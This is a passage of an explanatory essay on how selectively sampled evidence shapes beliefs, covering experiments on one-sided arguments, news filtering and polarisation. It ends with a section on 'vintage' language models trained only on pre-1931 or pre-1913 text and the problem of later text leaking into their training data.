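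Online ratings work similarly. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018) examined more than 80 million ratings in *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* and found that items with high averages tend to attract more new ratings than items with low averages. A restaurant with a few unlucky early reviews therefore takes longer to recover than an overrated one takes to fall. Counting meals instead of diners doesn't solve the problem here, because the pooled average itself affects how many people come.

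A natural experiment at Sciences Po, an elite French university, only partly supports the theory. The university assigns first-year students to groups almost at random, which let Algan and colleagues estimate how friendship changes political opinions. Friendship reduced the difference between two students' opinions by 40% of the standard deviation of such differences, apparently because friends with similar politics joined political associations together, as one would expect if shared experience matters. But friendship had no effect on pairs whose opinions started far apart, even though a friend with different views should be most likely to bring someone back to an idea they had dismissed. Perhaps students join an association only when both friends want to, like the diners who return only if both enjoyed the meal.

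### A diner who reasons perfectly

The diner in the first example was too quick to decide, after one bad meal, that the restaurant was as bad as possible. But Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic errors can remain even if learners reason perfectly and know how their sample came about.

Suppose restaurants differ in their share of good meals, and the diner starts out, as Anna did, treating every possible share as equally likely. After $k$ good meals out of $n$ at a restaurant, the diner's best estimate of its share is again $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Cooking at home is as good as a restaurant where half the meals are good, so the diner returns only while the estimate is above 50%. One bad first meal lowers it to 33%, and the diner stops going.

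Knowing the rule doesn't change that figure. Anna had to correct her estimate because whether a report reached her depended on its content. The diner decides whether to return based on meals already eaten, and the estimate includes those meals, so it needs no correction.

Over a very large number of restaurants, with no limit on visits, this happens:

| What happens | Share of restaurants | Diner's final estimate |
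|---|---|---|
| The first meal is bad and the diner never returns | 1/2 | 33% |
| The first meal is good, but bad meals later catch up and the diner stops | 1/4 | 50% |
| Good meals stay ahead and the diner keeps returning | 1/4 | 83% on average |

The average estimate is 50%, which is exactly right, and each individual estimate is as good as the evidence allows. For example, across all the restaurants the diner abandoned after one bad meal, a third of the meals are good. The diner is unbiased in both these senses, and also by Benjamin's definition, which concerns only errors of reasoning.

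Half of all restaurants are better than home cooking, but the diner ends up thinking so of only a quarter. Of the places abandoned after a single bad meal, one in four is better than home cooking. If the diner had to keep eating at every restaurant, as at an office canteen, they would eventually recognise all the good ones. So a rational person can end up favouring what they can't avoid. Le Mens and Denrell conclude that preferring one's own group, or whatever is popular, can be consistent with rational behaviour.

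Denrell proves in the 2024 paper that the average belief of Bayesian learners always equals the average of the prior, even when earlier beliefs affect how much they sample. This is because a rational learner who could predict which way the next evidence would move their estimate would already have moved it. But when payoffs and prior both follow bell curves, and better impressions lead to larger samples, more than half of learners end up below that average. The minority above it are further from it, which keeps the average unchanged.

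Le Mens and Denrell's result applies when the search is "interested", meaning that learners care about what they get while they are learning. Diners have to eat the meals, whereas an inspector who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to stop after a bad one. A diner who plans to stay in town for years should be more patient, because they can return many times to any good restaurant they find. But even a patient diner will eventually give up on some good restaurants.

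Real people are not always as quick to give up as this diner. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people seek out uncertain options but avoid them when uncertainty is particularly high. That curiosity should weaken the hot stove effect, because people are still unsure about a restaurant they have tried only once. Age also affects how much people explore. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, compared children and adults in a task where, as with the beans, they could approach or avoid each option. The children explored more and learned more.

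## People shown only one side of a question

The diner who gave up on a restaurant after one bad meal chose which evidence to miss. Often someone else selects the evidence, as when a lawyer presents one client's case or a news channel picks the stories that suit its viewers. This selection should do less harm when the audience knows about it. Anna, for example, could work out the clinic's true record once she knew her filter. Experiments have tested whether people make this kind of correction when they can.

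### Predicting a jury from one side's case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative named Thornton visits a drugstore to talk to its staff, and the manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks. He refuses, the manager has him arrested for trespassing, and Thornton sues for false arrest. His side argues that the store had let him talk to staff on the shop floor for three years and that it wanted to intimidate him. The store argues that the union contract allowed it to insist on the back room.

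Thirty-four students acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. About a hundred others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments, then estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. These students were well placed to correct for the arguments they hadn't read. The researchers told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and assigned the sides at random. Nobody had a stake in the cases. The arguments added no facts to the background, so the missing side's case was easy to guess.

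Their estimates still leaned towards the side they had read. The effect was larger in a later experiment, where 203 students watched videos of actors delivering the arguments, at nearly four minutes a side.

| Average estimate of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, six cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Videos, two cases | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

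Some lean toward the side they had read may be reasonable, because reading an argument shows how good it is. Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The confidence of those who had read one side is harder to defend, because they were missing half the arguments and should have given wider ranges. Their ranges were narrower, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel surer when their information is consistent.

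People who read only one side had no good reason to feel surer. Those who read only the plaintiff's written arguments predicted less accurately than the jurors. Those who read only the defendant's did as well as the jurors, but partly by luck. The other groups overestimated support for the plaintiff, and the defendant's arguments happened to bring readers' estimates closer to the true figure.

In the last experiment, 149 students read one side of each of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. Answering this one question reduced the gap between the predictions of the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they did not have a low opinion of the other side's case. They seem not to have thought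 about it before they were asked.

### Six numbers and a known filter

It is hard to say exactly how far a legal argument should move someone. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) avoided this problem by using numbers. A computer at the University of Bonn drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants guessed the average of the six and could earn up to €18 for accuracy.

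Each participant first saw one of the six numbers and said whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then acted like a news source that tells its audience what they already think, showing every remaining number on the side of 100 that the participant had chosen. If there were fewer than three such numbers, it added randomly chosen numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

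The rule makes the correction fairly easy. If someone said "above", every hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70. If they said "below", the best guess for each is 130.

In one round, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Suppose Anna sees a 150 first, as Enke's participants did, and Ben sees the 50 first.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
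| First number | 150 | 50 |
| Numbers shown next | 110, 150, 110 | 90, 150, 110 |
| Naive answer: the average of the visible numbers | 520/4 = 130 | 400/4 = 100 |
| Corrected answer | (520 + 2 × 70)/6 = 110 | (400 + 2 × 130)/6 = 110 |

If they both correct for the filter, they agree and are exactly right. If neither does, their answers differ by 30, even though both screens draw on the same six numbers.

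The median guess among Enke's participants in this round was 120, halfway between the naive answer and the corrected one. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number below 100 and a 130 in place of each one above 100. This group had the same information, but nothing was missing from the screen. Its median guess was 110. Over eight rounds, the guesses of the 74 people who faced the filter were on average about halfway between the corrected answer and the naive one.

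Few people consistently went halfway, though. For the 224 participants in three versions of the task, Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's guesses. About a third corrected more or less fully for the hidden numbers, and nearly a quarter ignored them completely. Many of the others were inconsistent from round to round, but their guesses also leaned towards the naive answer. Just over half of the participants followed one rule in at least three of the eight rounds, and 87% of these followed either the corrected rule or the naive one exactly.

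People might neglect selection because correcting for it is too difficult, or because they never think to do it. Enke's evidence mostly supports the second explanation. When he asked participants for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, nearly 80% answered correctly, so most could do the step that the correction requires. In another version, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so participants had no selection to correct for and only had to count each hidden number as 100. They still ignored the hidden numbers and averaged the visible ones as often as when the numbers shown were selected.

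Harder arithmetic also made the neglect worse. In one version, the only possible numbers were 70 and 130. In another, the high numbers were harder to add, such as 104, 128 and 148. For participants who had said "above", any hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. But participants with the harder numbers neglected the correction more, apparently because adding up the visible numbers distracted them from the hidden ones.

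When the instructions and the screen reminded people to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown them, the average distance towards the naive answer fell from 50% to 30%, and the median from 50% to 10%. Participants who had already played six rounds, and learned the true answer each time, neglected selection as much as beginners. In an earlier version of the experiment, people could see two other participants' guesses and then revise their own, but most left theirs unchanged.

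Selection neglect also appears when people learn from each other's outcomes. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in an investment game. It was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. More sophisticated investors turn down more of the bad projects, so their results make investing look safer than it is.

### Half an article

The participants in these experiments knew that some information was missing, but newspaper readers usually get no such warning. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied this situation with 1,261 Americans recruited online. They all read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school, which carried its own risks.

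A group of 252 people read the full article, which contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the arguments for merging and the neutral point, and 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral point. The people who read only one side did not learn at this stage that the other arguments existed.

About 88% of those who read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read everything and 23% of those who read the case against. Yet all three groups gave nearly identical ratings of how adequate their information was and how competent they were to decide. People who read only one side were slightly more confident in their recommendation than those who read everything, at 71 compared with 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each group also thought most other people would agree with them.

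It would be harsh to call this bad reasoning, because readers had no way of knowing that the researchers had removed a set of arguments, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge. They did have a clue, since the article described a choice with risks on both sides and then gave arguments for only one. But that clue was much weaker than the explicit warnings Brenner's students had. The experiment does show that feeling well informed is a poor guide to being well informed, since readers given half the arguments felt as well informed as readers given all of them.

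The researchers then gave half of the one-sided readers a second article with the missing arguments. They expected these readers to stick to their first opinion, and about two-thirds kept their recommendation. But enough switched that the group's final recommendations matched, overall, those of people who had read all the arguments from the start. The group's average confidence also fell from 71 to 67.

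Gehlbach and colleagues asked about an imaginary school, which few people have strong feelings about. They contrast their result with a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards.

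### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied people who do have strong feelings. Regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, spent a month watching CNN, which conservatives tend to regard as hostile.

Researchers used viewing records to find people who regularly watched Fox and hardly ever watched CNN. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, these people reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. In September 2020, two months before the presidential election, the researchers offered 304 of the 763 participants, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, and quizzed them on what they had seen. Over the month, this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, the Yale Alumni Magazine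 reported.

During the same month, CNN gave far more time to the severity of the pandemic than Fox, which played it down. CNN described voting by mail as largely secure, while Fox described it as highly vulnerable to fraud. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a network reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the network's side. This selection rule is much like the one in Enke's experiment, except that nobody tells the viewers what it is.

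*What If Fox News Viewers Watched CNN Instead?* (2022), from the news site *Political Wire*, and a report in the Yale magazine give these differences between the viewers who were paid to watch CNN and those who were not.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| **What they believed to be true** | |
| People suffer from long Covid | 5 points more likely |
| Many other countries controlled the virus better than the US | 6 points more likely |
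| Joe Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely |
| Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | 10 points less likely |
| **What they favoured** | |
| Voting by mail | 7 points more likely |

The first group of answers concerns facts, including facts about what political opponents want. On these, the viewers could learn something that Fox had seldom reported. Their opinions also changed, but mainly on matters that CNN had covered that month. They became more negative about Donald Trump, who was then president, and more aware of bias at Fox. They did not change their party, and the Columbia Journalism Review notes that their views on race, climate change and policing also stayed the same.

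The effects probably did not last. After the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox. Kalla told the Yale magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects appeared to have faded.

These differences understate the effect of switching channels completely. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying that they never told the group to stop watching Fox, and that some people recorded it to watch later. The experiment also paid only Fox viewers to watch CNN, and not the reverse. Broockman and Kalla expected Fox to hide bad news about a Republican president, and would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been in office. We therefore can't tell from the results which audience has the more accurate picture overall, or whether CNN viewers would have moved as much.

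### The case for motivated reasoning

Many psychologists think that people go on disagreeing partly because they see selected evidence and partly because they want some conclusions to be true. Ziva Kunda gave the classic account of the second reason in 1990 and called it motivated reasoning. On her account, people can't believe whatever they like. They also need a justification that seems reasonable, as Hyland and Albarracin (2025) emphasise in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*. What people want to be true affects which memories they search, which standards of proof they apply and when they stop looking.

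In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine raised women's risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but men showed no such difference. The difference among women disappeared when the article described the disease as mild. If heavy caffeine drinkers had doubted the article for some reason other than the threat to themselves, the same difference should have appeared among men, and it should not have depended on how serious the disease was.

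The legal scholar Dan Kahan extended the idea to politics. An ordinary person's opinion about gun laws or climate change has almost no effect on policy, but an opinion that offends their friends can do them a lot of harm. People may therefore benefit from reasoning towards their group's view, and those who reason well should be better at it.

Kahan and colleagues tested this by showing 1,111 American adults a table of numbers. For some, the table gave the results of a skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective at first sight because 223 is the largest number. As expected, people who were good with numbers gave the right answer more often.

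Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling in different cities. This time, people who were good with numbers did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. They tended to accept a first impression that suited them, and worked out the percentages when it didn't. The political gap was therefore widest among the people best at arithmetic.

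People with different politics also have different information. Someone who has read for years that gun bans work has some reason to double-check a table that appears to show the opposite, just as anyone would check a bathroom scale that was suddenly 20 kilos off. In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that many experiments on political reasoning can't separate the effect of what people want to believe from the effect of what they already believed. This objection applies less to Kunda's caffeine experiment than to Kahan's.

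More direct tests also give mixed results. If people believe what they want to be true, they should respond more strongly to good news than to bad. Benjamin finds that psychology research supports this almost unanimously, but the evidence from experimental economics is "rather muddy".

Hyland and Albarracin take a middle position. In their model, people weigh how useful a belief is against the penalty for changing it, which rises with the distance between the old belief and the new one. A belief can be useful without being true, for example by bringing comfort or acceptance by a group. Simulated people who follow this rule show familiar patterns, such as favouring evidence that confirms their views and disagreeing more after seeing the same evidence. Hyland and Albarracin call this adaptive, since changing one's mind does carry penalties. But they also cite research in which American partisans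 greatly overestimated how harshly their own side would punish them for dissent, so people may be avoiding a penalty that is mostly imaginary.

Three of the four studies show that one-sided evidence can divide people without any such motive. Brenner's students had no stake in the lawsuits, Gehlbach's readers had none in the school, and Enke's participants lost money by getting the answer wrong. Motives may still matter in politics, where people do have stakes.

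The Fox experiment is the only one of the four that tests motivated reasoning where it should apply. Loyal Fox viewers' opinions moved towards CNN's, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that they would reject CNN's reports or even harden their views. Casas and colleagues likewise found little evidence that news from the other side backfires. This counts against the simple version more than against Kunda's, because a month of detailed reports could make the old conclusions hard to justify. Her theory could also explain why most viewers went back to Fox once they were no longer paid to watch CNN.

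### The case for reasonable disagreement

Other researchers doubt that lasting disagreement needs motives or mistakes. In 2014 the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that correct use of Bayes' rule could produce the results of many experiments in which people move apart on shared evidence, including ones like the death penalty study. If two people differ only in how likely they think a claim is, the same evidence must move them in the same direction. But it can move them in opposite directions if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, as Nielsen and Stewart's two polling experts did.

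The further belief is often about how someone selected the evidence. Suppose two viewers each think a president is equally likely to have handled a crisis well or badly. That evening, a news channel leads with a story about the president's bad manners.

The first viewer trusts the channel and thinks that rude presidents tend to be careless ones. This viewer would expect the channel to lead with such a story 30% of the time if the president had handled the crisis badly, and 10% if the president had handled it well. The viewer's probability that the president did badly therefore rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%.

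The second viewer thinks the channel is hostile and always leads with the worst story it has. If the president had done badly, the channel would usually have something worse to report than bad manners, so it would run this story only 20% of the time. If the president had done well, it would run this story 60% of the time. For this viewer, the probability that the president did badly falls to 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

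The second viewer's reasoning might sound like an excuse, but it can be tested. If the manners story is good news about the president, its absence must be bad news, so when the channel leads with anything else, the second viewer should raise the probability of failure from 50% to 67%. Someone who treats both kinds of evening as good news is not following Bayes' rule. Researchers could test for this by asking people in advance what they would conclude from each possible report, then checking whether they stick to it.

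Jern and colleagues showed that polarisation can be rational, but not that it usually is. The second viewer's distrust is reasonable if it rests on the channel's record. If the viewer instead adopted it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, the distrust is itself a product of motivated reasoning.

The Fox experiment suggests that the second viewer is not typical. If most Fox viewers had treated CNN's reports as evidence for the opposite, their views would have moved away from CNN's. It is less clear why the effects faded. People's beliefs may well drift back when they return to their usual news. But these viewers had become more aware of what Fox leaves out, and a careful reasoner would have kept correcting for that after returning. If they stopped correcting, either accuracy was not their main reason for watching or, like many of Enke's participants, they no longer thought about what they weren't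 seeing.

Enke's experiment is evidence that some disagreement is unreasonable. Many of his participants didn't apply the selection rule, even though they knew it, had shown that they understood it and would have earned more by applying it. A reminder that added no information changed their answers. They were making a mistake, though not because of wishful thinking.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further than Jern and colleagues, arguing that reasonable people can foresee that their opinions will move apart. The rational diner could never foresee which way the next meals would move their estimate, but that result assumes a rational person always knows what their evidence supports. Dorst thinks evidence is often ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure how to respond to it.

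Dorst's example is a word puzzle that depends on the hidden toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the player sees letters that fit a word, such as P_A_ET, which can become "planet". If it lands tails, the player sees letters that fit no word. A player who finds a word knows that the coin landed heads, but a player who finds nothing can't be sure whether there was no word or they missed it.

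Suppose players find half of the words that exist. A quarter of all players then find a word and are certain of heads. Among the rest, the coin landed heads a third of the time. If all of them knew this and lowered their estimate to 33%, the average over all players would be exactly 50%. But a player doesn't know how likely they were to spot this particular word, and may have a nagging sense that there is one. Dorst argues that it can then be reasonable to lower the estimate less, say to 45%. The average becomes

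$$\tfrac14\times100\%+\tfrac34\times45\%\approx59\%.$$

A second group plays with the rules reversed, so that a word means tails. Its average estimate for heads will be about 41%. Everyone could have predicted this gap before looking at the letters. Searching is still worthwhile because it makes each group more accurate, reducing the average squared error of their estimates from 0.25 to 0.18. In Dorst's experiment with such puzzles, the two groups' estimates did move apart.

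Political arguments may work the same way. Finding a flaw in a study is clear evidence against it, but failing to find one is ambiguous, because the reader may have missed it. Dorst argues that people with limited time can reasonably focus on studies that conflict with their beliefs, since those seem more likely to have flaws. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty will then find flaws in different studies and disagree more, even if both care only about the truth.

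Dorst's argument may not apply to players who keep score, because they would learn how many words they miss and could then lower their estimates to the correct 33%. This matters less in politics, where people who criticise studies seldom get such feedback. A more serious objection is that people may not choose which studies to pick apart for the reason Dorst gives. If they choose studies because they dislike the conclusions, then motivated reasoning affects where they search for flaws, and rational polarisation affects how they respond to what they find.

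None of the four studies tests Dorst's account directly, but Gehlbach's comes closest. Its readers had little reason to look harder for flaws in one side's arguments than in the other's. Once they had all the arguments, their recommendations as a whole matched those of people who had read everything at once. Researchers could test Dorst's account directly by repeating the experiment with a subject people care about and randomly assigning which side's arguments each reader must check for flaws.

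## Language models that have read nothing after 1913 or 1930

Researchers can control what people read during an experiment, but not what they learned before it. If they train a language model from scratch, they can control all the text it learns from. A few groups have trained "vintage" models this way, using only text written up to a chosen date, called the knowledge cutoff.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

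One of the largest vintage models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training data consists of 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. The team chose that date because American copyright no longer covers works from 1930 or earlier.

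The team also trained a twin model with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the modern web. Like Anna and Ben, the two models learn in the same way from different samples. The twin did better on average in standard tests. Its lead on knowledge questions roughly halved once the team removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930. On core tests of language understanding and numeracy, the two scored about the same.

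Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the knowledge gap comes partly from the subjects that old texts cover and partly from bad scans. Everything in talkie's corpus was once on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, the team trained some models on old texts converted by such software and others on human transcriptions of the same texts. With equal computing, the models trained on the converted texts learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on the transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie's sample is therefore noisier than its twin's, as well as older.

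To see whether talkie's knowledge really stops at 1930, the team measured how improbable it finds later events. The measure is called surprise:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a description of the event, and a byte is about one character. If surprise rises by 0.1 for a 100-character description, the model's probability for it is about a thousand times lower. The team used nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

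A vintage model can learn a little about things missing from its corpus. When the team showed talkie example programs in Python, a modern programming language, it wrote a few correct programs of its own, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The team hoped to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026. It had apparently not appeared by mid-September, when the page by Levine and colleagues still described it as a plan and new studies were using the 13-billion-parameter model.

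### Testing a cutoff of 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text written between 1700 and 1913, the last year before the First World War. Nearly 98% of that text comes from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes British parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court.

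They repeated the surprise test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and added a modern model, Llama 3.1, as a control. For the vintage models, surprise began to rise shortly before their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama, it was mostly flat and fell slightly for recent events. The control matters because descriptions of recent events might have been harder for any model to predict.

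Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, a correct answer had to give the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question, while the lenient standard didn't require the year. The table also includes two multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 25%.

| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
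| Tokens in the corpus | 260 billion | 54 billion |
| Recall of events before the cutoff, strict | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Recall of events before the cutoff, lenient | 53.3% | 20.3% |
| Recall of events after the cutoff, strict | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Recall of events after the cutoff, lenient | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Easy school science questions | 55.8% | 43.3% |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 49.8% | 36.1% |

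The models recalled almost nothing from after their cutoffs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they had read nothing from those years. TypewriterLM also failed to recall most events from before 1913, the period its corpus was supposed to cover, so it could have read about many later events and failed to recall those too.

The multiple-choice tests put vintage models at a disadvantage because the questions are in modern English. Luo and colleagues selected questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from a set about everyday scenes and used a modern model to rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Part of the usual gap between vintage and modern models therefore comes from testing them in the language of the modern web.

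### How later text gets in

Both corpora contain some text from after their cutoffs, a problem known as temporal leakage. For example, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, as the US president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

One cause of leaks is that libraries often attach an old date to newer text. For instance, a modern edition of an old book may be listed under the original date but have a new introduction. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The catalogue could list a volume under the year its series began, so volumes from decades after 1913 passed the filter.

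Setting a cutoff is even harder when books have no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. The first version assigned each undated book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century material but hardly anything from the two centuries before 1840. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it began to write the next one, which dates from 1851.

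Liu then redated the books with the help of a modern model, removed most of the later material and trained a new model. The new model's surprise, relative to a modern model's, was already rising for events of the 1820s and 1830s. The court chronicles that supply much of its information stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Other vintage models probably have a similar gap, since people keep writing about events for decades. A model with a 1930 cutoff can learn from fifty years of writing about 1880, but only from the earliest accounts of the 1929 stock market crash.

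Liu also trained smaller models with the same design but different corpora. For the model whose corpus ended in 1840, relative surprise was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Adding later court records reduced the difference to 16%, which is good evidence that the missing records caused much of the extra surprise.

Modern influence can also enter during post-training, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first turned old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias into pairs of instructions and responses. But they then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give answers that Claude preferred. Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on its conversations with another Claude model.

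A judge that rewards what a modern reader likes can change a model without teaching it any facts about the years after 1930. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists popular on websites.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting a training answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", appeared in the historical source it came from. They still used modern models to select answers and to write some of the questions. They also concede that modern social values could have leaked in without their tests detecting it. Filtering by word can catch "television" but can't as readily catch a modern attitude expressed in old words.

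### Asking a modern model to play the part

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 would be much easier than training one only on older text, but it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing this, especially for knowledge that is only indirectly related to the question. If asked which country is most likely to start the next European war, the model can avoid mentioning Hitler and still choose Germany because it knows what happened. Its answer wouldn't show what the evidence available in 1930 supported.

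Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, compare this kind of role-play to costume drama, where the characters have period manners and modern assumptions. They trained their own small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked it about a computer, it could draw only on Victorian ideas and described a "hypertrophied lung". The answer is wrong, but knowledge of modern computers didn't shape it.

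*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write from a particular position in the past. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and avoid famous authors whose work modern models might have memorised. Many questions specify whose view the model should give. One asks how important Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, thought the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memo. A colonial government report of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit, which is also an authentic historical view but the wrong answer to this question.

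The researchers measured performance in two ways, which gave very different results. The first compared the probability a model gave to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. Of the models they could test this way, talkie did best. It favoured the authentic passage in 25% of the writing tasks and 40% of the fill-in-the-blank tasks, compared with 14% and 18% for its modern twin.

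Second, each model wrote its own answer, and a Claude model compared it with authentic and flawed ones. The scale is set so that authentic passages average 90. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the highest writing score, 71.7, while talkie scored 32.9. By the researchers' conversion, this gap means a human reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to talkie's about 70% of the time.

Modern models can follow complicated instructions and contain a great deal of information about the past, but their answers are still recognisable as pastiche. For example, they put too many "thees" and "thous" into Victorian dialogue and make female characters too pious. Several of them were better at detecting pastiche than at avoiding it, and could usually tell their own poor answers from authentic ones.

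The choice of model depends on the purpose. A good imitation by GPT-5.6 may be enough for a classroom conversation with an imaginary Victorian. Fine-tuning can make a modern model sound even more like a writer of the period, but the model keeps its later knowledge. To find out what a learner would conclude from old evidence alone, researchers need a model like talkie, even if it writes badly.

Even talkie doesn't write exactly as someone in 1930 would, because its corpus covers many decades and nothing in its pretraining ties its output to one date. When Underwood and colleagues asked for text from a particular year, talkie's style was on average about 13 years too modern. The newer GPT-6 Astra was off by only four years.

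### People who left no books

Even with a perfect cutoff, talkie would not represent the typical person of 1930. Many people never published anything, and libraries kept only some of what others published. Yakura and colleagues note that the surviving record favours literate people with ties to institutions, and contains much less everyday speech or writing by marginalised groups. Scanning and text recognition can add other biases.

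Grigorian and Yaghoobian found that parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the 136,302 texts in their Victorian corpus, and that "he", "him" and "his" appear five times as often as "she" and "her". TypewriterLM's corpus comes mostly from one American university's library and contains little by English speakers outside the United States and Britain. Underwood and colleagues deliberately included writing by women and a formerly enslaved man, as well as books published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mainly reflects elite experience.

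As with other selection bias, adding more books from the same libraries or weighting texts more heavily would not fix this. For instance, such a corpus may describe farm labourers mainly in the words of magistrates and reformers.

A person in 1930 also learned from family, work and neighbours, and had read only a tiny fraction of the text talkie was trained on. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat a vintage model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as a substitute for someone alive at the time.

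### Were people better a hundred years ago?

Yakura and colleagues used talkie to study how people today imagine the past. In 2023 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported that people consistently think others have become less kind, honest and good. Mastroianni and Gilbert call this belief an illusion. People's answers to survey questions about the morality of their own time have stayed roughly the same over the years, and experiments in the United States suggest that cooperation between strangers has increased since the 1950s.

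They explain it by two kinds of selection. People hear more bad news than good about their contemporaries, and their memories of bad things fade faster. Suppose someone hears 60 bad stories and 40 good ones about other people every year. Twenty years later, they remember a quarter of the bad stories and half of the good ones from the first year, which leaves 15 bad and 20 good. The first year now looks 43% bad to them and the present year 60% bad, so morality seems to have declined even though the two years were identical.

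Memory can't directly explain people's beliefs about life a hundred years ago, because almost nobody remembers it. Those beliefs come from other sources, and Yakura and colleagues tested whether conversations with talkie would change them.

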